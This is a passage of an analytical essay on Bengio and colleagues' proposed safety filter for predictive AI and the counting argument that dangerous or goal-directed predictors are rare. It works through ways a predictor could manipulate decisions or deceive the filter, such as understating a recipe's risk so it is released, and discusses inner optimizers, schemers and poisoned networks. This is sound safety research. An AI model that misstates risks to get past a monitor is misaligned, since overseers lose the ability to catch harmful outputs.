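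If no forecast is self-confirming, they suggest publishing one that comes close. In the intensive care unit, the forecast with the smallest mismatch is again 70%, and it leads to the same deaths as before. Their safety filter might not reject this forecast, because it compares each answer with giving no answer, and patients without a forecast might get no extra care either. The hospital would need a further rule that favored saving patients.

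Another approach is to ask for a forecast for each possible action. The honest forecasts for the hospital are a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it. But a predictor scored on the outcome scores better if the hospital withholds care, because its expected log loss is 0.33 nats without extra care and 0.50 with it. It can get the hospital to do this by claiming that extra care would make death even more likely. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the claim. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike prevents such lies if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

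Hudson avoids this result by using two or more predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the hospital toward an easily predicted outcome then helps every predictor equally, so none of them gains, but a predictor still gains by correcting another's lie. In small experiments, this kind of training prevented manipulation and could also remove it from models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the method would offer little protection against an error they all shared.

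### Misleading answers to safety questions

A predictor can also steer events by giving misleading estimates to the safety filter that checks its answers. The filter takes the predictor's estimates of the chance of harm with and without an answer, converts each chance p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a set limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.5, and the correct chances are 30% with the answer and 1% without it. The log-odds rise by 3.75, so the filter withholds the answer. If the predictor reports 1.5% instead of 30%, the rise is only 0.41, and the filter releases the answer. The predictor could get the same result by reporting the correct 30% but overstating the chance without the answer as 25%, which makes the rise 0.25.

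A predictor that overstates the risk of an answer can also do harm, for example by suppressing a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and note that cases where silence is dangerous need a separate analysis.

A misleading safety answer has to be false, unlike the threatening email or the self-confirming forecast. But it is hard to detect, because nobody can compute the correct posterior for such a question, and a single outcome can't distinguish a risk of 1.5% from one of 30%. The network might contain the information that a recipe is deadly, use it when answering questions about chemistry, and still give a low figure when the filter queries it about harm. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

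Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem with a component called the Explainer, which generates intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as "these steps yield a toxin" and "the user intends to carry them out". The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and the final answer depends on these probabilities. To produce a falsely low estimate of harm, the predictor would have to assign a false probability at some step, which might contradict its other estimates. Training penalizes such contradictions, and people can read the statements.

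This works only for knowledge that the Explainer can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that the problem is "not fully resolved", since the network might represent some things in a form that no statement can express. They worry most about an inner optimizer, a search process that arises in the weights and pursues a goal no one specified. It might produce sensible explanations on most subjects and distort only the answers that matter for safety. They have no method that is sure to detect this, but they argue that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and that very few predictors give such a combination.

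## The argument that goal-directed predictors are exponentially rare

The claim that very few predictors would give such a combination of false answers first appeared in the 2025 talk, where Bengio applied it to agents in general. The argument has four steps.

1. To reach a hard goal reliably, a predictor has to give many answers that work together.
2. A predictor picked at random is unlikely to give any particular one of these answers.
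3. The chances multiply, so the probability of giving all of them shrinks exponentially with their number.
4. Predictors that pursue hard goals therefore fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, and training that does not look for them is unlikely to land on one.

Bengio concluded from the Go example that the volume of goal-directed predictors shrinks exponentially as their score in bits increases. This is true by definition, since a score of n bits means a share of 2⁻ⁿ. The claim that harmful goals have high scores does need support, and it depends on the first three steps.

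The calculation also covers only one goal, fixed in advance, while a predictor might pursue any of many goals. This matters little if the goals are hard enough to achieve. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ goals can be described in at most 100 bits. If each takes 500 bits to achieve, the share of predictors that achieve at least one of them is below 2¹⁰¹ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 2⁻³⁹⁹.

### From agents to dangerous predictors

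In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on global problems, Bengio described a result he was then writing up. He said the predictor would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, where "challenging" means that an untrained network with random weights could achieve it only by incredible luck. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harms that such a network might well cause.

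The paper that followed still links its argument to agency. It treats behavior as showing a visible sign of intention when it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behavior would almost never reach. But the paper counts dangerous predictors, which it defines without mentioning goals.

The definition starts from a harm event H, a statement people choose in advance that will turn out to be true or false. In one of the paper's examples, H is true if the system has reduced people's ability to inspect it or shut it down, perhaps by copying its weights to an outside server. In another, H is true if money, computing power or political influence has become concentrated in one actor's hands beyond a set level. Choosing H well is a hard ethical problem, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the designers. They think an imperfect choice is good enough, because H affects only the filter and the analysis.

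The safety filter applies its limit to one answer at a time and relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor that misjudges harm will also misjudge itself, so the paper uses the exact posterior P to judge the predictor as a whole. For a predictor Q, the added risk is

a(Q) = logit P(H | Q's filtered answers are released) − logit P(H | no answer is ever released),

where logit p is the log-odds of p and negative values count as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is above a second limit, called A_safe, which applies to the whole period of use. Suppose H has a 1% chance of happening if the predictor never answers anything. With A_safe set at 1, the predictor is dangerous if using it would raise that chance above about 2.7%.

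A predictor can be dangerous in this sense without having a goal, for instance because it has learned to report low risks for a whole class of chemicals. A predictor whose goal is to nudge the price of orange juice, however, would not count as dangerous unless H concerned that price. Bengio and colleagues include ordinary errors on purpose, since the harm is the same whether it comes from an inner optimizer or a bad approximation. This makes their result more useful for safety and lets them avoid disputes over what an agent is. It also means they do not estimate the share of goal-directed predictors, and that share could be fairly large even if dangerous predictors were extremely rare.

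### Counting within a loss band

The share of dangerous predictors among all predictors would not settle much. Training moves toward low loss, and low-loss predictors are themselves extremely rare. Dangerous predictors could make up one in 10⁵⁰ of the whole space and still be common among the accurate ones. The paper therefore sorts predictors by their training loss into narrow bands of equal width and asks what share of each band is dangerous. The largest of these shares is

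R_shell = the maximum over all bands B of μ(dangerous | loss in B),

where μ is the initialization distribution. The paper's main theorem says that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most R_shell multiplied by the enrichment, the factor by which training can raise the share within a band.

Nobody can compute R_shell for a real network. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing it by searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands, especially the bands where networks spend most of their training. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random sampling helps little at low loss, because an untrained network almost never has a low loss. They present the claim as a conjecture, supported by a structural argument but not proved in any specific case.

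### Twenty errors in a thousand answers

A small example shows how the structural argument works. Suppose each predictor answers the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and one band contains every predictor that gets exactly 20 of them wrong. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ such predictors, and we give them equal weight. Now suppose that a certain harm follows if a predictor wrongly answers "safe" to ten particular questions. The other ten errors can fall anywhere among the remaining 990 questions, so the share of the band that makes the ten harmful errors is

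C(990, 10) / C(1000, 20) = (20 × 19 × … × 11) / (1000 × 999 × … × 991) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁹,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Every predictor in the band is equally accurate, so this rarity has nothing to do with accuracy. It arises because errors can fall in many places and only a few arrangements do this harm.

| Errors that lead to the harm | Share of the band |
|---|---|
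| One particular error | 2% |
| Two particular errors | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Five particular errors | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Ten particular errors | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Any ten out of 20 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Any ten out of 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Any ten out of 200 | 0.2% |

Each additional particular error cuts the share by a factor of at least 50, as the argument requires. But harmful predictors are much less rare if the harm can come about in many different ways. A plan that needs any ten of 200 warnings to be missed would succeed with about one predictor in 430. Bengio and colleagues allow for this with a term for the number of harmful patterns, which they have to assume is not too large.

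The share also depends on the band. Among predictors with 100 errors, the share that make all ten harmful errors is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Among those with 500 errors, the average if each answer were a coin toss, it is about one in 1,070. Only one predictor gets all 1,000 questions wrong, and it makes all ten harmful errors. R_shell is the maximum over bands, so in this example it equals one and the theorem gives no protection.

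That is partly due to the choice of example. A predictor that was wrong about everything would be useless to anyone with a harmful plan, so it would probably not be dangerous under the paper's definition. The appendix also gives a better bound, which weights each band's share by the chance that training is in that band at a given step. Still, the example suggests the argument is strongest for predictors that are already accurate and weakest early in training, when errors are widespread.

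### The chatbot illustration

The paper's own illustration involves far more errors. A predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this would take a long period of gradual influence, with the filter passing 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

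0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the true share, which this calculation does not establish. The caveat matters a great deal because the errors are plainly not independent. One chatbot writes all the replies, so a predictor that fails to recognize a manipulative remark to one user will probably miss it with the next. If the predictor misjudges each kind of harmful reply either always or never, the share is 10⁻²⁰⁰ for 100 kinds and 10⁻¹⁰ for five.

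The exponent therefore depends on the number of independent errors that a harm requires, which the paper calls the harm coordination dimension, m. The number of harmful replies can be a very poor indicator of m. The paper does not estimate m for any real network.

It could be as low as one, because the filter depends only on the difference that releasing an answer makes. If a predictor's estimate were the same whether or not an answer was released, the filter would release everything.

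An untrained network whose outputs are all close to 50% behaves this way. Bengio and colleagues argue that this starting point is conservative, because a missed warning requires a very low estimate of harm. That is true of a filter that applies a cutoff to the estimate itself, but their filter applies the cutoff to the difference. An untrained network would do little damage, because its other answers would be worthless. A network that had learned chemistry well but still ignored whether an answer was released would be a much more serious problem, and it would need only that one defect.

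### The geometric version

Real predictors return probabilities, so their errors differ in size as well as in which questions they affect. The paper's appendix therefore represents each predictor as a point in a space with one axis per question, where its position along an axis is its error on that question. The posterior is at the center. If the loss depends only on the distance from the center, the predictors in a narrow band of loss form a thin spherical shell, and picking one at random amounts to picking a random direction.

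Suppose there are d questions, of which m matter for the harm. The appendix gives each predictor a score, the share of its total squared error that falls on those m questions. In a random direction, the average score is m/d, which is 1% for 10 harm questions out of 1,000. A dangerous predictor has to concentrate its errors on the harm questions and so needs a score well above the average. For any threshold v above m/d,

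Pr(score ≥ v) ≤ exp[−(d/2) D(m/d ‖ v)],

D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.

The 2026 paper mistakenly reverses the two arguments of D. For a threshold of 0.1, this gives an upper bound of 4 × 10⁻³², far below the exact probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The standard bound puts the average first, as in the list of known results in *Sharper Perturbed-Kullback-Leibler Exponential Tail Bounds for Beta and Dirichlet Distributions* (2025). The corrected values for 1,000 questions and 10 harm questions are as follows.

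| Threshold for the score | Exact share of predictors | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (twice the average) | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 (five times) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.10 (ten times) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The correction changes the numbers by many orders of magnitude, but predictors that put ten times the usual share of their error on the harm questions are still extremely rare, and those that put twice the usual share there are still not rare. The score also treats errors the same whether they make the harm look more or less likely. If all ten errors have to be underestimates, the fraction of predictors that qualify falls by a further factor of 1,024.

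### Where the rarity comes from

Bengio and colleagues attribute the rarity mainly to the enormous number of questions that a predictor can answer. A slightly weaker bound for the same geometry, from the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), makes this easier to check. If β is the number of times by which the threshold exceeds the average score, then

Pr(score ≥ β m/d) ≤ exp[(m/2)(1 − β + ln β)].

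With ten harm questions, this gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for β = 10 and 0.22 for β = 2. The total number of questions, d, affects the right-hand side only through β. At twice the average, the exact share stays near 3% whether there are a thousand questions or a billion.

Adding questions therefore makes dangerous predictors rarer if harm requires a fixed share of the total error, such as a tenth. With more questions, a tenth of the total becomes a larger multiple of the average error per question. But it seems more natural to assume that harm requires errors of a fixed size. Reporting a 30% risk as 1.5% gets a dangerous recipe past the filter no matter how many unrelated questions the predictor can also answer.

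The paper's loss is an average over questions. If all questions count equally, β is the squared error required for the harm on each harm question, divided by the average squared error per question in the band. Adding more questions of the usual difficulty changes neither number. The rarity then depends on how many independent harmful errors there are and how accurate the predictor's other answers are. It can still be extreme, since with β = 2 and 1,000 harm questions instead of ten, the bound is about 10⁻⁶⁷.

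This weakens one step in the appendix. Its bound on the share of dangerous predictors in a band at initialization is

exp(K + ln N − dΨ).

N is the number of harmful patterns, K measures how much the initialization distribution favors harmful errors compared with an even spread over the band, and dΨ is the exponent from the geometry. Bengio and colleagues expect ln N to grow in proportion to m, the number of independent errors, and dΨ to grow with the far larger d, which would make dΨ much larger than ln N. If harm requires errors of a fixed size, dΨ also grows only with m, and which term is larger depends on the particular harm, as in the earlier example where any ten errors out of 200 were enough.

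### Errors that the loss barely registers

The shell is round only if the loss penalizes errors on all questions equally. If it penalizes errors on some questions lightly, predictors can make large errors there without leaving the band, so the shell is stretched in those directions. Suppose each of the ten harm questions has a hundredth of the weight of each other question. An error on a harm question can then be ten times as large and add the same amount to the loss. In a typical predictor, about half of the squared error would fall on the harm questions, so a score of 0.1 would be ordinary.

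Bengio and colleagues recognize that their exponent can collapse in this way, so they require the training objective to give safety questions a minimum share of the total weight. A rule like this is necessary because, among a million equally weighted questions, ten errors as bad as reporting 30% as 1.5% would raise the average loss by less than a hundred-thousandth of a nat.

The rule controls how much weight safety questions get, but training also needs a way to detect wrong answers. Most of these questions concern disasters that have never happened, so the records provide only indirect evidence about them, through general facts about chemistry, computers and human behavior. An error that contradicts these facts will also make the predictor less accurate on other questions. But training may not detect an error about a mechanism that no record covers, even though the ideal objective would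 penalize it.

### Harms outside the argument

The argument does not apply to harms that a single wrong answer can cause. One set of working instructions for a deadly toxin may be enough if the filter passes it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions are safety questions and an error on any one of them is enough to cause harm. About 88% of the predictors in the band with 20 errors are then dangerous. LawZero states that its safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes, and protection against these has to come from the predictor's accuracy and from cautious limits in the filter.

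Harm can also build up from answers that are each acceptable. Suppose the filter withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of H by 0.1 or more, and releases 100 answers that each raise them by 0.09. If the increases add up, the chance of H goes from 1% to about 99%. This can happen without any error by the predictor, so even the exact posterior would be dangerous behind such a filter, and so would most predictors close to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior is safe over the whole period of use. They suggest setting a fixed limit on total risk and dividing it among the answers, which would work for a limited number of answers if we knew how their risks combine.

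The counting also assumes that nobody chooses questions because the predictor gets them wrong. Every predictor in the example has 20 errors, so an opponent who can find the useful errors can exploit an ordinary predictor. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called a fully adversarial contest hopeless for the filter, because a neural network will always make some mistakes and a clever enough agent could learn where they are. He proposes training the agent and the filter together, so that the agent is never rewarded for exploiting answers the filter is unsure about. The 2026 paper covers only the predictor and does not address such attacks, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors.

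## Why the answer depends on how predictors are counted

Accurate predictors are exponentially rare too, yet training finds them. In the example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, only about one predictor in 3 × 10²⁵⁹ makes exactly 20 errors, if every predictor counts equally. The figures for real networks are far more extreme. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model produced by an ordinary training run. They estimated that randomly initialized weights would have a one in 10^(360 million) chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model.

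Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to a creationist argument about proteins. The creationist argues that nature could not have found useful amino-acid sequences by chance because they are a minute fraction of all possible sequences. But training does not draw predictors at random, just as mutation and selection do not draw sequences at random.

Bengio and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing only predictors with equal loss, since the pull toward accuracy cannot favor one of these over another. But predictors with equal loss can still differ in other ways, especially simplicity, that affect how often networks produce them. The share of 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for ten particular errors came from weighting every predictor in the band equally, and real networks do not start from such an even distribution.

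### Weighting predictors by simplicity

A common alternative is to give each function a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of its shortest description, so functions with larger k get less weight.

Suppose that adding the rule "understate harm on topic X" to an accurate predictor takes 30 bits. This multiplies the predictor's weight by 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. Its knowledge of everything else might take billions of bits to describe, but other accurate predictors need roughly the same bits, so those bits cancel when we compare predictors. The rule takes 30 bits whether topic X covers ten questions or ten thousand. The mental-health chatbot illustration instead treated 10,000 missed warnings as independent, which gave a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

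The figure 10⁻⁹ is a weight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ is a share of a band, so the two can't be compared directly. Dividing the weight by the total weight of the band converts it to a share. Suppose topic X covers 20 of the 1,000 questions, including the ten that matter, so that the rule produces exactly 20 errors. Nearly all of the other 3.4 × 10⁴¹ predictors in the band have scattered errors that no short rule generates, so their descriptions must list the errors. Stating how many errors there are takes about 10 bits, and stating which ones takes 138. Each of these predictors therefore has a weight of 2⁻¹⁴⁸, and together they weigh about 2⁻¹⁰. The harmful rule's weight of 10⁻⁹ is about 2⁻³⁰, so its share of the band is about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million.

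| Assumption about the band with 20 errors | Share with the ten harmful errors |
|---|---|
| All predictors count equally | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Simplicity weights, one harmful rule of 50 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Simplicity weights, one harmful rule of 30 bits | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, plus one harmless rule of 5 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Simplicity weights, 1,000 harmful rules of 30 bits | 0.1% |

Dangerous predictors are still uncommon in most of these cases, but their share now depends on the length and number of harmful rules instead of the number of errors they cause. It also depends on how much of the band consists of simple predictors with harmless faults.

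The 30-bit figure is only an illustration. The rule is short in English because English has words for most topics. In a network, the number of bits it takes to add the rule depends on what the network already computes. A network that is accurate about chemistry must already distinguish toxins from other substances in some way, so adding a fault that affects only toxins might take few extra bits.

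Some harmful faults might make a predictor simpler. A predictor that ignores whether an answer is released, and so gets everything past the safety filter, takes fewer bits to describe than one that takes this into account. Simplicity then favors the faulty predictor, and only the loss counts against it.

A goal can also be a short description of a large number of errors. "Give whatever answers make it more likely that the dam gets built" might determine thousands of answers at once. Kosoy's measure of agency gives high scores to behavior with a goal that is short to state but hard to achieve. Counting errors separately is therefore most misleading for goal-directed predictors. However, the full description also has to include a way to work out which answers would get the dam built. A predictor that can forecast how people react to its answers may already have much of this machinery. The extra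 bits would then specify the goal and let it affect the output, but nobody knows how many bits a large network would need for that.

### The initialization distortion

The main theorem in the 2026 paper uses R_shell, the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band. R_shell weights predictors by the initialization distribution, which already includes whatever preference for simplicity the network has. The paper counts all predictors equally only in its later argument that R_shell is small.

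The paper's appendix first bounds the dangerous share under a neutral reference, which stands in for an even spread over the band. It then converts this into a bound for the actual network with a term called the initialization distortion, written K in the bound discussed earlier. For any relevant set E of predictors,

share of E at initialization ≤ e^K × share of E under the neutral reference.

If K is zero, the network is no more likely to start with a harmful pattern than the even count implies, but if K is 10, it could be about 22,000 times more likely. The full bound on this probability is exp(K + ln N − dΨ), where N is the number of harmful patterns and dΨ is the exponent from the even count. Once K + ln N reaches dΨ, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

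For the ten harmful errors, the exponent from the even count is about 42, since e⁻⁴² is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁹. If only one pattern is harmful, a distortion of 42 would cancel the whole bound. The 30-bit rule raises the share to one in a million, which corresponds to a distortion of 28.

For the chatbot's 10,000 errors, the exponent is about 46,000. If one rule produced all of them and made up a millionth of its band, K would be only 14 less than that exponent. Each further error the rule covers adds equally to K and dΨ, so a more elaborate harm no longer makes the predictor rarer.

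Bengio and colleagues set K to zero in the neutral case and suggest that starting with outputs near 50% could even help their argument. But a typical untrained network has a high loss, and the bound must also hold for the rare random weights that give an accurate predictor. The paper does not estimate K for the loss bands that contain these weights. Showing that K grows no faster than the number of harmful errors would not be enough, because dΨ may grow no faster than that number either.

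### What small networks favor

If a network is small enough, one can directly measure which functions it tends to compute before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used networks that read seven binary digits and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They estimated each function's complexity by applying a standard compression method to its list of 128 answers.

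With ordinary settings, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K now stands for the function's complexity in bits. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects nearly cancel. Random weights therefore produced simple functions about as often as complex ones, even though almost all possible functions are complex.

They then weakened this simplicity bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random weights mostly produced them. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. A learner that chose with equal probability among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did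 no better than chance.

Counting every predictor equally is therefore a bad description of the networks that work best. But these results don't show that a particular 30-bit rule has a weight of 10⁻⁹. The theory behind them gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, up to constants that depend on the network, and some simple functions can have probabilities well below that limit. Seven binary digits are also too few to represent anything like a topic or a plan.

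An earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), tested whether training preserves these initial preferences. It examined stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. The researchers trained a million networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits until each made no errors on 10,000 training images. They then recorded how each network labeled the same 100 new images.

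There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as even or odd. To compare with SGD, the researchers drew a million labelings from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. The posterior removes every function that makes an error on the training images and keeps the initial probabilities of the rest. In both samples, the same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability, and their probabilities in the two samples usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error rates were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. Experiments with other training methods, pictures of clothing and film reviews gave broadly similar results, though the match was sometimes looser.

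If this also held for large predictors, training itself would do little to raise the share of goal-directed predictors within a loss band. It would also preserve any bias from the initialization, so the size of the distortion K would matter even more.

Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others, but that errors on different images were nearly independent. Multiplying the individual error rates gave accurate estimates of how often a network got several images wrong together. This supports the rarity argument, which multiplies probabilities in the same way. However, the 100 digits had little in common that could make a network fail on many of them at once, whereas questions about the risks of one toxin depend on the same few facts. A closer test would train networks on digits that include no sevens with a crossbar, then test them on many such sevens.

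### Measuring the volume of a trained network

Sampling doesn't work for larger networks, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a network that training has already found. They move its weights in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a small threshold, usually an average of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the boundary these points form to calculate the network's local volume, which is the probability that randomly initialized weights would fall inside that boundary.

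One experiment compared two image-recognition networks with 3.4 million weights each. The first was trained normally, while the second was "poisoned", meaning it was also rewarded for doing badly on images kept out of the ordinary training data. Both did well on the training images, but at the end of training the poisoned network had the smaller volume. This agrees with the rarity argument, since the network with the hidden fault was less probable under the initialization distribution.

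For much of the first 30,000 training steps, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. It also differs greatly from a predictor that understates harm on one topic. The poisoning made the network fail across images in general, and behavior that fits every training image but fails on similar new ones takes many bits to describe.

The method is also too imprecise to test for a short harmful rule. A 30-bit rule would change the volume by about nine orders of magnitude. The simplest estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their improved estimate is to the true value.

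They also doubt that training real networks samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Within a region of low loss, gradient descent pushes the weights together much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, which distorts the probabilities. They find it more plausible that training reaches separate regions in proportion to their volume. Simple functions would then still be more likely, but this weaker hypothesis implies less about equally accurate predictors within the same region.

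### Counting in the opposite direction

Others have used counting to argue that dangerous AIs are likely. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only because this will help them gain power later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two versions of his argument. In the strict version, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. In the "hazy" version, there only seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some reason to rule it out.

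Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. Their example is a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. Requiring a function to get 992 training examples right shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. Almost all the remaining functions are useless on new sums, so by counting we should expect the network to memorize the examples and learn nothing about addition. But networks trained on those examples do learn to add new numbers. Networks can also reach bad solutions, since other researchers had deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and guessed at random on everything else.

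They blame the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Applying it to orientations would make every resting position of a die equally likely, but a die almost never stops on a corner. If the possibilities are only that an event happens or doesn't, the rule gives every event a probability of one half.

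The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle from edge to edge. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choosing both endpoints at random on the circle gives a probability of 1/3.
- Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the line through it at a right angle, gives 1/2.
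- Choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. Similarly, "most possible AIs" means little without a way of sampling AIs.

Defenders of counting can reply that overfitting was once a serious problem, and that networks now generalize well because people spent decades finding methods that work. They can add that nobody has comparable methods for preventing scheming. The experiments with seven binary digits give this reply some support, because networks with a poorly chosen initialization did much worse. But even those networks had a strong bias toward simple functions, so careful engineering doesn't fully explain why the even count fails.

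A commenter on the forum post argues that the method of drawing hardly matters, because friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any method not designed to favor them. The post's author replies that among all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, vanishingly few would produce one with legs, but evolution produced legs easily because they were useful. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count resembles how people actually train AIs.

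Simplicity could also favor schemers. Carlsmith considers the possibility that a schemer's goal is very simple, since almost any goal would do, while a well-behaved AI needs a more complicated one. Belrose and Pope answer that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then calling schemers simple assumes that they are likely. Belrose and Pope also point to evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a chance to escape. That is a reasonable point about schemers, but a predictor that always understates the harm of one topic needs no such sudden change.

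### Does the objection apply to dangerous predictors?

The two counting arguments are compatible. Carlsmith counts the possible goals of AIs that already have goals and earn high reward. Bengio and colleagues count dangerous predictors among all predictors with the same loss. Suppose one predictor in a trillion pursued a goal, and 99% of the goal-directed predictors were schemers. Schemers would then be extremely rare among predictors overall, even though they were the norm among goal-directed ones.

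The 2026 paper also avoids some of the objections to Carlsmith's argument. It specifies that predictors are drawn from the initialization distribution, so its theorem does not have the problem in Bertrand's paradox. It counts answers instead of goals, which matters because Belrose and Pope particularly object to treating goals as something that exists before behavior. And it has a separate term for how much training increases the dangerous share.

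The addition example casts more doubt on the estimate that R_shell is small. It compares only functions that fit all 992 training sums, so all of them are in the same band of training error. Counting these functions evenly still predicts the wrong outcome by an enormous margin, so comparing only predictors with equal loss is not enough to make an even count reliable.

The 2026 paper's argument concerns the many predictors that have the same loss, and the objective in the paper does not determine how networks distribute probability among them. A defender could point out that this objective covers every kind of question, including questions about harm, while the training error in the addition example depends only on 992 sums. The broader objective would give a higher loss to a predictor with many wrong answers about harm, but many other predictors would still have the same loss.

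The addition example also gives some reassurance, because it shows why a preference for simplicity usually counts against deliberate distortions of the truth. Networks learn to add because one short rule gives all 100 million correct answers. "Add correctly, except when the first number is 4,071" would fit the training data just as well if no example contained that number, but the exception needs extra bits. A preference for simplicity penalizes long lists of unrelated errors even more. It penalizes short exceptions and missing knowledge least, and counting all predictors equally doesn't show how common these faults are.

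### An estimate for agentic functions

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) defines an ideal agent by a formula that combines curiosity, empowerment (the ability to affect the future reliably) and a term for inner goals. He calculates that only a tiny share of all possible reward functions come close to this ideal, but claims that networks learn agency quickly.

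Suppose a reward function assigns a number between 0 and M to each of n situations. If it counts as agentic only when every number lies within ε of the ideal value, the agentic share is about

(2ε / M)ⁿ.

Kapelko chooses ε using a result about how large a network of fixed depth must be to approximate a smooth function. For a network with 20 layers and 10¹⁰ weights, he gets ε = 10⁻³⁶⁰. With M = 1 and 100 situations, the share would be about 10⁻³⁵⁹⁷⁰.

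This number does not measure how rare agents are. The result about network size concerns how precisely a network could approximate a function, not how closely a function must match the ideal to behave like an agent. A function that differed from the ideal by 10⁻³⁰⁰ would not count as agentic, although nobody could detect the difference. With a tolerance of 0.01, the share rises to about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The calculation also doesn't depend on agency, so it would give the same share for any other target, such as the function that best describes an accurate weather model.

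The argument for fast learning has similar problems. Kapelko states that his agency function is smooth and convex, where convex means roughly that it has a single valley, and applies known results about how fast training converges for such functions. But he argues only for smoothness, and even that is doubtful, since empowerment involves taking a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions can have a sharp corner. The convergence results also require the loss to be convex in the quantities that training adjusts, and a deep network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. Finally, the same results would apply to any convex problem with a sparse solution, so they give no reason to expect networks to learn agency faster than anything else.

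## Whether the exact posterior favours any outcome

The counting arguments concern predictors that differ from the posterior. They would offer little reassurance if the posterior itself favoured some outcomes, because even perfect training would then produce a predictor with a preference. In the 2025 talk, Bengio claims that the posterior is not agentic, whether it comes from unlimited data or from the finite dataset of one training run, and he bases this on the comparison with a simulator of the laws of physics. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a proof instead, but it establishes a weaker claim than the absence of agency as he defines it in the talk.

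### What Bayes' rule leaves out

Suppose a town asks whether its levee will hold next spring. Two theories fit the records of past floods equally well. One gives the levee a 90% chance of holding and the other gives it 10%. If the theories also start with equal priors, the posterior forecast is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Every number here comes from the prior, the records or a theory. Publishing 0.5 might make people evacuate, and publishing 0.9 might keep them at home, but neither fact enters the calculation. A forecaster who wanted a particular result would instead publish the figure q that maximizes

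E[U | do(publish q)],

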